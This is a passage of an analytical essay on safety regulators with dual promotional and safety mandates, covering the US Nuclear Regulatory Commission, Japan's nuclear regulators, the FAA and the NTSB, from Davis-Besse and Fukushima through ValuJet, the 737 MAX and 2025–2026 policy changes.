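Separation did not protect the NRC from capture either, even though the agency had no mandate to promote nuclear power. In 2001 its staff suspected cracks in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse and wanted the plant to shut down for inspection by the end of the year, but the NRC let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

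### The complaint that the NRC blocks nuclear power

Supporters of nuclear power have long made the opposite complaint, that the NRC is too cautious. Officials may lose their careers for approving a bad reactor, but the harm from delaying a good one falls on others. The NRC also bills applicants by the hour, so a slower review costs them more.

The record partly supports this complaint. No company took a reactor from application to operation under the NRC until Georgia Power started Vogtle 3 in 2023. NuScale, which designs small reactors, reported spending more than $500 million to develop its first design and prepare the application for certification. It applied at the end of 2016 and received formal certification in 2023.

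Devanney goes further in *TMI Lessons* and questions the premise behind the 1979 reforms, that accidents like Three Mile Island are intolerable. The official inquiries assumed this, although the accident caused no detectable radiation harm to the public.

The evidence on costs is less favourable to the complaint. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that American construction costs per kilowatt rose by 187 percent between reactors begun in 1967 and those begun in 1972. The AEC licensed that construction while it still had its mandate to promote nuclear power. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) attributed over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising labour. It also found that safety rules explained only part of the later rise in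 the cost of containment buildings.

Demand, interest rates and construction matter too. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, when electricity use was growing more slowly than they had forecast and interest rates were high. Licensing the Vogtle plant took about four years, but construction took more than ten and ran far over budget.

Licensing time understates the regulatory burden, because NRC rules also govern how a company builds, documents and changes a plant. The NRC has probably made reactors more expensive. But costs were already climbing steeply before the split, so a regulator's lack of interest in nuclear power can't be the main reason they rose.

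### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan kept promotion and safety together for much longer. From 2001 its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) sat inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power. Officials rotated between NISA and the rest of METI. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office was supposed to check NISA's work, but it had few staff and little power.

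On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded its backup generators. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people left their homes.

The Diet, Japan's parliament, set up its own investigation commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a professor of medicine. In its July 2012 report, the commission called the accident "profoundly manmade". It found that NISA and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, but NISA did not make TEPCO act.

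This was drift, since NISA knew about the hazard and could have updated its rules. The NRC, the separated regulator, did better in at least one respect. It ordered emergency measures at American plants after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission also found that NISA had not passed these measures on to TEPCO, and thought they might have prevented the accident.

The commission blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and said the industry had captured the regulators. Japan is an imperfect test of dual mandates because METI and TEPCO usually wanted the same thing, which makes the ministry's influence hard to separate from the industry's. Some evidence does point to the ministry. In July 2011 Chubu Electric, another utility, disclosed that NISA had asked it to arrange friendly questions from local people for a 2007 public meeting on nuclear fuel. This is a clear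 example of absorption, because the safety agency was doing its host ministry's promotional work.

Japan's reform was a case of displacement, in which the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission on 19 September 2012. The prime minister appoints the NRA's five commissioners with the Diet's consent, and the authority is attached to the environment ministry, which has no duty to promote nuclear power. A "no-return rule" bars its officials from going back to ministries that have that duty. Most of its first staff nonetheless came from NISA, as most of the NRC's had come from the AEC. The Diet's commission had warned that renaming institutions would not be enough.

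The NRA has been much stricter than its predecessor. It issued new standards in July 2013 and applied them to existing plants. By the end of 2025, 14 of the 54 reactors that existed before the accident had restarted. In November 2024 the NRA refused a restart for the first time under the new standards, because an active fault might run beneath the Tsuruga 2 reactor. The government wanted more reactors running, so the refusal is evidence against absorption.

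Even so, nuclear power's promoters have regained some influence. In 2023 the Diet moved the limit on reactors' operating lives out of the law that the NRA enforces and into one that METI administers. Time that a reactor spends shut down for safety reviews no longer counts towards its 60-year limit. One of the five NRA commissioners voted against the change, an unusual public split. The Diet then added new inspections of ageing reactors, which the NRA carries out.

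### Promotional aims return to the NRC

The U.S. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with support from both parties, and President Joe Biden signed it in July 2024. The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power. The new statement, from January 2025, keeps public health and safety but adds "enabling" the use and deployment of nuclear technology.

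This was layering, and it left the NRC with a mild dual mandate, because an official can fail at "enabling deployment" by being slow. Supporters can answer that the Act did not change the standard of adequate protection, and that a review can be efficient without being lax.

President Donald Trump went much further on 23 May 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14300. It directed the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on extending the lives of existing ones within a year. It also required fixed caps on the hourly fees the NRC recovers. Power Magazine describes the caps as the means of enforcing the deadlines. If a review overruns, the applicant stops paying for it. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhaul* (Domínguez, Camacho and Allen, 2026) reports that the aim is 400 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2050, about four times the present capacity.

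The order also called for a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives deadlines of nine months for proposals and 18 months, or 23 November 2026, for final rules. In March 2026 NRC officials still expected to meet the final deadline, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). But the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) shows that, as of 1 September, the NRC had scheduled the final versions of 15 of the order's 28 rules for 2027.

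Part of the delay comes from the White House. Trump has required independent agencies to send it their significant rules for review, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that supports nuclear power, puts the average wait for NRC rules at 70 days. The added review also gives the president's staff a chance to change a safety rule before the public sees it.

The changes that matter most for safety stood as follows in late November 2026:

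| Subject | Change | Status | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Applicants may rely on reactor tests that the energy or defence departments authorised | Final rule, announced 22 October 2026 | Layering |
| Contested hearings | Hearings start before staff finish their technical review; most should end in about a year, the simplest in six months | Final rule, announced 30 October 2026 | Displacement |
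| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Reviews concentrate on new designs and issues important to safety | Direct final rule, announced 12 November 2026 | Displacement |
| Small, lower-risk reactors | A separate and faster licensing route | Proposed 1 May 2026; final rule due January 2027 | Layering |
| Radiation protection | The NRC drops the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" | Proposed 15 July 2026; final rule due February 2027 | Displacement |

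In 1956, the AEC tried to keep this same advisory committee's doubts about the Fermi reactor confidential. *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the committee's current chairman supports the new rule, and a part-time panel can reasonably skip routine cases. The risk depends on who decides which cases are routine. The AEC's engineers did not expect the cooling tests of 1970 and 1971 to fail, and the committee was useful partly because it examined matters the staff considered settled. The NRC also chose a direct final rule, a shortened procedure it reserves for changes it considers uncontroversial.

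The radiation proposal would end a principle that goes back to the AEC's "design objectives" of 1971. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, reports that the legal dose limits would stay the same, and that a "graded approach" would require stricter precautions as a worker's dose approached the limit. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change would remove ambiguity without lowering safety standards.

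The principle that doses be kept "as low as reasonably achievable" is ambiguous and gives inspectors a good deal of discretion, but that discretion has pushed doses down. The limit for workers is 5 rem a year, and average measurable doses at American plants have been about a tenth of a rem. Without the principle, a company could legally let doses rise to the limit. It is uncertain whether any would, because insurers, unions and established routines may also keep doses down.

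The NRC has meanwhile become faster, mostly under its old rules. In a May 2026 statement, the NRC reported that it had renewed the licence of the Robinson plant in under 12 months, its fastest renewal ever, and had issued the first construction permit in decades for a commercial advanced reactor, to TerraPower. By then it had finalised only five of 27 planned rules, and those mostly concerned procedure. The faster reviews support the critics who thought earlier ones were needlessly slow. They also weaken the case for rewriting the safety rules, since the NRC sped up without doing so.

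The September 2026 *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, from the pro-industry Nuclear Innovation Alliance, backs much of the programme but asks for "guardrails" to keep protection adequate. It also asks the NRC to publish what its staff send to the commissioners and how the commissioners vote. Without those records, outsiders can't tell whether the commissioners are overruling their own safety staff, which is the most important thing to know when judging whether the safety mandate is being absorbed.

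### Test reactors without an NRC licence

On the same day in May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14301, which created a second route around the usual licence by letting companies build test reactors with the Energy Department's authorisation. The target was for three to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. In August 2025 the department chose ten companies, which had to use their own money and sites. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE fast tracks test reactor projects* (2025) explains that they did not need an NRC licence.

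Four reactors authorised by the department met the deadline, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026). Oklo, another of the chosen companies, announced in August that its test reactor in Texas had also reached criticality. These are real achievements, but they show little about safety in commercial use. The Department of Energy (2026) described the fourth reactor's test as a "zero-power" demonstration, meaning it produced almost no heat, whereas most serious reactor accidents involve a failure to remove heat.

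The Energy Department descends from ERDA, which took over the AEC's development work in January 1975. The department promotes nuclear power, and under the pilot programme it also judges whether the reactors are safe. For these reactors, the government has recombined the two roles that Congress separated. In January 2026 NPR reported that the department had cut hundreds of pages from the programme's safety and security requirements and shared the new versions with the companies before the public had seen them.

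The 1974 Act allowed the government to run research reactors without an NRC licence, but required one for reactors meant to demonstrate that a design was ready for commercial use. The department classes the pilot reactors as research. This looks like conversion, because the wording of the Act has stayed the same while an exemption for research is being used to help private companies bring products to market.

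The NRC's October rule connects the two routes. Under Executive Order 14300, the NRC should focus on new risks in a commercial application and not revisit those the department has already addressed. The final rule is more cautious. Applicants must still show that they comply with NRC requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). How independent the review remains will depend on whether NRC staff feel free to question the department's conclusions.

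### The president's power to remove commissioners

In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner and former chairman, without giving a cause. The 1974 Act allows a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction".

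A year later the Supreme Court largely settled the matter in the president's favour. *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned Rebecca Slaughter, whom Trump had removed from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an agency with the same protection. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled by six votes to three that the protection was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed it. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it.

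The decision formally covers only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of commissions without cause. The Court treated issuing binding regulations and judging cases in-house as executive powers, and the NRC does both. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence. The main exception so far is the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their protection in a separate decision the same day.

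The ruling was displacement for the FTC, because the Court struck out a rule. The NRC's rule is still on the books but probably no longer works. In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, commissioners with secure jobs were defenders with a veto, and the ruling greatly weakened that veto. Their grid would therefore predict less layering and drift and more displacement and conversion. The NRC's rewriting of its rules fits that prediction, although it began before the ruling.

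A respectable argument for presidential control is that voters can hold a president responsible for a regulator's failures but have no hold over commissioners with fixed terms. The Kemeny Commission wanted the NRC to have a head the president could remove because it believed this would make the agency safer. The argument depends on the president wanting strict regulation, as people expected after Three Mile Island. A president who has promised to quadruple nuclear power puts the same kind of pressure on the NRC as the Joint Committee once put on the AEC, and moving a safety agency out of a promotional ministry does not protect it from pressure that comes from the president.

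Congress still has some ways to protect an agency. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members for a commission to act, or a supermajority vote that would need support from the minority party. Such rules might keep one party from controlling an agency, but they could slow the agency down or stop it from acting. Congress could also take back powers it has delegated.

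### Effects on safety so far

No measured decline in reactor safety can yet be traced to these changes. This is unsurprising, because most of the new rules that affect safety were not in force by late 2026, existing plants still run mainly under the old rules, and the new test reactors have barely operated.

Accident counts will be a poor measure of reactor safety for years. The NRC's working target is no more than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation, or roughly one every 106 years across about 94 reactors. If the risk were ten times higher, the country could expect one about every 11 years, but would still have a 63 percent chance of going any five-year period without one.

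Workers' radiation doses, unplanned shutdowns and inspectors' findings should respond sooner, and all three appear in regular reports. Inspectors' findings have become harder to interpret because the NRC has also "rebalanced" its oversight to match plants' safety performance, so fewer findings could mean safer plants or less inspection.

The law firm Morgan Lewis noted an unprecedented number of vacancies among the NRC's senior staff in 2025. An agency that loses experienced reviewers while its deadlines get shorter may miss more faults, and nobody would know until the plants it approved had been running for some time.

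## The Federal Aviation Administration

Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress split, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has remained a single agency. Since 1958 it has had to encourage flying as well as make it safe. In 1996 Congress rewrote the agency's statute to rank safety first, so the FAA's record since then shows how much such a ranking can do when both duties stay in one agency. The FAA also matters to AI policy because Anthropic has proposed aviation-style testing for advanced AI.

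### The 1958 Act and the ValuJet crash

The *Federal Aviation Act of 1958* required the FAA's administrator to regulate air commerce to "best promote its development and safety". A separate section directed the administrator to "encourage and foster" civil aeronautics. The Act did not rank these aims, but it required the administrator to consider the airlines' duty to operate with the highest possible degree of safety. In an undated speech in the archive of the U.S. Department of Transportation, an FAA official maintained that safety had been the agency's principal mandate from the start.

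The FAA became part of the Department of Transportation in 1967. By the 1990s the department was promoting cheap air travel, and *A Call for FAA to Change*, a June 1996 article in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that the department had certified 39 new jet airlines since early 1993. It had an office to help applicants through the process. The FAA had about 2,500 inspectors for all airlines and no plans to add more. This was drift, because the department encouraged a growing industry to grow further without adding inspectors.

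ValuJet was one of the new airlines. On 11 May 1996, its Flight 592 caught fire after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The fire began in oxygen generators that a maintenance contractor had packed improperly. They were in a cargo hold with no smoke detector or extinguisher.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot write rules. In *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997), it blamed the contractor, the airline and the FAA for the crash of Flight 592. The board had recommended fire detectors and extinguishers for cargo holds like Flight 592's in 1988. The report's conclusions, which the FAA (2022) has posted on its website, include a finding that the plane "would likely not have crashed" if the FAA had required them.

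The FAA had rejected the 1988 recommendation because it thought the equipment would cost more than it was worth. This is weak evidence of absorption, since presidents required executive agencies of every kind to weigh costs against benefits. The FAA's handling of ValuJet is more troubling. According to the Monitor, FAA inspection reports in February and early May had indicated that the airline should go through certification again, but the FAA let it fly until 17 June. Less than three weeks before the crash, Transportation Secretary Federico Peña had praised low-fare airlines for enlarging the market. The department's enthusiasm may have slowed the FAA down, though a shortage of inspectors could also explain the delay.

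### What Congress removed in 1996

The day after the FAA grounded ValuJet, Peña asked Congress to give the agency "a single primary mission: safety". Congress responded that October with a section of the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996* headed "Elimination of dual mandate". It changed the wording as follows:

| Subject | 1958 Act | After the 1996 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of aims | None | "safety and security as the highest priorities in air commerce" |
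| Purpose of regulating air commerce | To "best promote its development and safety" | To best promote safety |
| Policy on civil aeronautics | "promotion, encouragement, and development" | "encouraging" and developing it, "including new aviation technology" |
| Administrator's direct duty | To "encourage and foster the development of civil aeronautics and air commerce" | To "encourage the development of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce" |

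The first three rows list aims that the administrator must consider, while the last is an order. Congress removed the order to develop air commerce but kept the one to develop civil aeronautics. That order is in *49 USC 40104*, whose heading still includes "Promotion of civil aeronautics." According to notes in the U.S. Code (2019), an earlier recodification had dropped the words "and foster" as surplus, so their removal was unrelated to ValuJet.

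The House had wanted to strike the promotional language from the direct duty too. The Senate preferred to add safety to that duty, and Congress adopted the Senate's version. The congressional negotiators wrote in their report that they did not intend "any changes in the FAA's current organization or functions". They wanted to address "public perceptions" that promoting air commerce might conflict with regulating it.

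The amendment was mostly layering, because Congress added a clause ranking safety first but left the duty to encourage aviation largely intact. The clause still helps an FAA engineer argue with a manager about a known hazard, but it helps less when the manager believes the aircraft is safe and sees no conflict to resolve.

### How manufacturers certify their own aircraft

An airliner needs three kinds of FAA approval. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate approves the manufacturer's system for building it, and an airworthiness certificate approves each finished aircraft.

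For a new design, the FAA and the manufacturer first agree on which regulations apply. The manufacturer then writes certification plans that set out the tests and analyses it will use to show compliance. The FAA decides which plans its own engineers will review and which it will delegate to the manufacturer's employees. Those employees check the evidence on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA issues the type certificate at the end.

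The 1958 Act already let the administrator delegate inspections, tests and even the issuing of certificates to any "properly qualified private person", and it defined "person" to include companies. The FAA delegates mainly because the engineers who know most about a new aircraft usually work for its manufacturer. Cost is another reason. In 2019 the FAA's acting administrator told Congress that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

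New technology adds to the shortage of expertise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied how the FAA could use its existing powers to govern AI in aircraft and air traffic control. The two common obstacles it identified were in-house talent and testing methods.

In 2005 the FAA adopted a new system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which Boeing joined in 2009. The change moved much of the supervision from the FAA to the manufacturer:

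| | Individual designees | ODA before the 2020 reform |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the authority | An engineer or inspector | The company |
| Who selects the people | The FAA appoints each one | The company selects the members of its ODA unit |
| Whom they deal with | FAA specialists directly | Mainly the company's ODA managers |
| What the FAA supervises | Each person's work | The company's procedures, with checks on samples of the work |

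The FAA has final authority under both systems. The 1958 Act lets the administrator reverse a designee's decision and withdraw a delegation at any time "for any reason which he deems appropriate". A company manager may not overrule a unit member's safety finding, but the company controls that member's pay and career.

FAA managers can also overrule the FAA's own engineers. On the 737 MAX, FAA specialists wanted better protection for the rudder cables in case an engine burst and threw out fragments. Boeing objected to the redesign, and FAA managers accepted its position. Taking work back from the manufacturer wouldn't help in cases like this, where the FAA's specialists have already found the problem.

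### The 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which affected how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added flight software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

In the original design, MCAS acted only when it detected both a high g-force and a high angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight, removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software now relied on a single angle sensor, and if that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

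In a June 2020 report, the Transportation Department's inspector general described how the FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had presented MCAS as a small addition to an existing system, and the FAA paid it little attention. The FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing's unit, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA's test pilots knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but its key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements did not.

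Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training, so it had a strong commercial reason to keep training short. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020 that Boeing had known since 2012 that one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator, and had judged the result "catastrophic". Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency. In 2015 one of them asked colleagues whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS, but Boeing did not pass the question on to the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents in this role reported undue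 pressure.

The FAA certified the first MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

The FAA's decision between the crashes to let the MAX keep flying is harder to excuse than the original certification, because by then it knew about the hazard. After the Lion Air crash, it ordered airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. In December 2018, an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a software fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the fix, and the public learned of the estimate only at a congressional hearing a year later. Delegation was not to blame, because the FAA made this decision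 itself. Its officials may have trusted pilots to follow the reminder, but they withheld a finding that would have hurt both Boeing and the FAA's reputation.

Official reviews disagreed about how much the certification system was at fault. The House committee's Democratic majority wrote of "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". An international panel of regulators, led by a former NTSB chairman, found in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it. But a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures and that delegation was sound in principle. It also doubted that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have made it safer.

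Boeing's concealment explains part of the failure. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA officials about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud. A regulator with no duty to encourage aviation could have been deceived too. Europe's aviation safety agency also approved the MAX, relying heavily on the FAA's work.

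The remaining failures look more like capture than absorption, because the pressure on FAA staff came mainly from Boeing. Congress added to that pressure in October 2018, weeks before the Lion Air crash, with a law requiring the FAA to fully delegate the functions listed in a manufacturer's approved manual unless an inspection or investigation showed a need for limits. The 1996 ranking clause was in force throughout and didn't prevent any of this.

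### Delegation since the 2020 reform

Congress changed direction in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the people whom large manufacturers choose for their ODA units, and it assigns advisers whom unit members can contact directly. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and supervisors who interfere with a unit member face civil penalties. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating work on critical design features.

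These rules address the specific ways MCAS got through certification. They restore some of the older system's direct contact while keeping the manufacturers' expertise, but manufacturers still pay the unit members. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings.

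A month before the panel reported, a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the plug's bolts. The FAA then limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. In September 2025 it proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations that included pressuring a unit member to approve a MAX that did not meet standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. The case shows that the pressure continued after the reform, but also that the unit member resisted it and the FAA was willing to act.

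The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors issued the certificates in alternating weeks. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the two groups reached similar findings, and that in July 2026 the FAA gave Boeing responsibility for all certificates on both models. By then the monthly limit on MAX production had risen to 47.

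The weekly turns were a sensible test because they let the FAA compare Boeing's inspectors with its own before trusting them. But both sides knew about the comparison, so the result may not hold once it stops. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said government inspectors could now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production.

This decision covers finished aircraft, not the approval of new designs, where the MCAS failure occurred. Boeing never lost its wider ODA authority, which the FAA renewed for three years in 2025.

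The most recent design approval came in October 2026, when the FAA certified the largest MAX after years of delays. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reports that the certification triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet. Congress had helped Boeing by exempting the last two MAX models from a deadline for modern cockpit alerting systems, but in return it required other safety improvements, including a better check on the angle sensors.

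### The commercial space office

The FAA also licenses private rocket launches, through an office that moved there from elsewhere in the Transportation Department in 1995. In 1996, Congress removed promotional wording from the aviation law but not from the space law, under which the department must still both protect the public and "encourage, facilitate, and promote" private launches.

Since 2004 the space law has also barred the FAA from setting most safety rules for passengers and crew. Congress reasoned that designers need time to learn and that people who fly can accept the risk if they know about it. Companies must inform passengers of the risk in writing, and the FAA may restrict a design or practice only after a death, a serious injury or an event that nearly caused one. The ban was due to end in 2012, but Congress has repeatedly extended it, most recently to January 2028.

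The office's clearest failure came in 2014, when Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test flight, killing the co-pilot. The NTSB found that the designers had not protected against a pilot unlocking the movable tail too early. It also found that pressure to approve permits within 120 days and an unclear line between protecting the public and making the flight succeed had interfered with the FAA's review.

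However, FAA-licensed launches have not killed or seriously injured any member of the uninvolved public. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no evidence that the office's promotional work had damaged its safety work, though it warned that conflicts could arise as the industry grew.

The industry has since grown a great deal, and the government wants it to grow much more. The FAA licensed about 150 launches and reentries in fiscal 2024. Daleo (2026), in *FAA Examining 11 Rules to Streamline Commercial Space Activity*, reports a goal of 10,000 licensed activities a year by 2035. The U.S. Department of Transportation promised to "cut red tape" and "supercharge American space dominance" when it announced five proposed rules in 2026.

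The proposals affect safety requirements as well as paperwork. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) describes a November package, based on a 2025 executive order, that would change how companies show they have guarded against accidents with multiple casualties. Ryan's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (2026) reports that the proposals cover the requirements for aborting a flight and the risks of reentry, and that a broader overhaul of licensing will follow in 2027. None of this was final in early December 2026.

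Faster licensing can be reasonable, since the existing rules are complicated and a slow review does not by itself protect anyone. In *Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*, the department also announced a hiring push. More staff could improve reviews as well as speed them up, but the department presents the new staff as a way to streamline licensing.

As launches become more frequent, the total risk to the public could rise even if nobody weakens the FAA's limit, because the limit applies to each launch separately. For each launch, the expected number of serious injuries and deaths among the public may not exceed one in 10,000. At that limit, the country would expect one casualty about every 67 years with 150 launches a year, and one every year with 10,000. Most launches should fall well below the limit. The FAA has already seen signs of the problem, and Daleo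 notes that the agency warned pilots to watch for "catastrophic failures" before it began considering lighter rules.

### The fall in airline deaths

The best evidence in the FAA's favor is that flying became very safe under its oversight. A crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009. In the almost sixteen years that followed, accidents on US scheduled airlines, excluding small commuter planes, killed two passengers, while the airlines carried hundreds of millions of people a year.

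Much of the improvement came before Congress changed the FAA's mandate, when the statute still treated development and safety as equal aims. An agency with a dual mandate can therefore do good safety work for decades. The insurer Allianz calculated that the United States had 40 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than two a decade later. The 1959 rate is a rough guide because early jets made few flights, but risk clearly fell a great deal under the FAA.

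This is easier in aviation than in nuclear power because accidents happen often enough for engineers to learn from them. Passengers can also avoid airlines and aircraft they distrust, so an airline loses business soon after a crash. Serious reactor accidents were too rare to put the same pressure on the AEC.

Close cooperation with the industry also seems to have helped. In 1997 a White House commission under Vice President Al Gore called for cutting accident rates by a factor of five within a decade, according to AVweb's *Final Report of the Gore Commission on Aviation Safety and Security*. The FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to find the most common causes of fatal accidents and agree on remedies. The team estimates that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008.

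Part of this work depends on airlines and pilots reporting their own mistakes. The 1996 Act encouraged voluntary reports by letting the FAA keep them secret if publishing them would discourage people from reporting. A more distant regulator might receive fewer reports. But this secrecy also means outsiders see less of what the FAA knows, which makes it harder for them to notice if the agency neglects a hazard.

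Flying also became safer outside the FAA's jurisdiction. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death per boarding had fallen from one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, navigation and pilot training spread across countries with different regulators. According to an expert the Monitor interviewed, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand had already separated promotion from safety by 1996. Because the trend abroad was similar, it is hard to credit either the FAA's combined mandate or its later amendment with much of the improvement.

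### Independent investigation

Under the 1958 Act, the Civil Aeronautics Board investigated accidents. It also regulated fares and routes and had its own duty to promote aviation. In 1967 Congress moved accident investigation to the new NTSB, which it placed inside the Transportation Department for administrative purposes. A 1974 law removed the NTSB from the department, effective in April 1975. Congress reasoned that a body whose findings might embarrass other agencies had to be "totally separate and independent" from them.

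A design fault in the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 showed why this mattered. In 1972 a cargo door blew open on an American Airlines flight over Ontario, but the crew landed the plane. The NTSB recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor. The FAA's administrator agreed with the manufacturer to address the door through a voluntary service bulletin rather than a binding order. In March 1974 a cargo door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

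The NTSB cannot compel the FAA to act, but it can publish a finding and require a written response within 90 days, so the FAA has to make any rejection public. Agencies and companies have adopted roughly four in five of the NTSB's recommendations. The FAA did not require smoke detectors and fire suppression in cargo holds like ValuJet's until 1998, ten years after the NTSB first asked for them and two years after the crash.

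The NTSB also faces the shortage of expertise that leads the FAA to delegate. It has only about 400 staff, so it invites manufacturers and airlines to help gather facts. A manufacturer that expects lawsuits has reason to steer the investigation, but the NTSB keeps these participants out of the analysis and determines the cause itself.

Independent investigation has probably done more for safety than the 1996 amendment. The negotiators who wrote the amendment did not expect it to change how the FAA worked, while the NTSB's recommendations led to specific equipment and training rules. This judgment rests on cases, however, and we can't know how safe flying would have become without the board. The accident rate was already falling steeply before the board became independent in 1975, and many of its recommendations took effect only after further deaths had put pressure on the FAA or Congress.

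The board's independence is less secure than it was. In May 2025 President Trump removed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, without publicly giving a cause, although the law protects members from removal without cause, as it protected NRC commissioners. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, that protection may not survive. The board has a better argument than the NRC for keeping the protection because it issues no binding safety rules, but it does decide appeals when the FAA suspends a pilot's licence.

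On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. It was the first major US airline crash since 2009. The helicopter was flying a route that passed beneath the approach to one runway, with very little vertical separation.

The NTSB soon found 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near the airport. In 85 of these cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had the data but had not moved the route. In January 2026 the board concluded that the causes included the placement of the route, the FAA's failure to review it, and the FAA's failure to act on earlier warnings. It also blamed controllers' heavy reliance on pilots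 to see and avoid each other, a practice that kept traffic moving.

This was drift, because the FAA left the route in place as traffic and close calls increased, nearly three decades after Congress had made safety the highest priority. The FAA's wish for efficient traffic resembles promotion, but the agency also had a different conflict of interest. It both runs air traffic control and oversees its safety, so a finding against the route would have faulted the agency's own operation.

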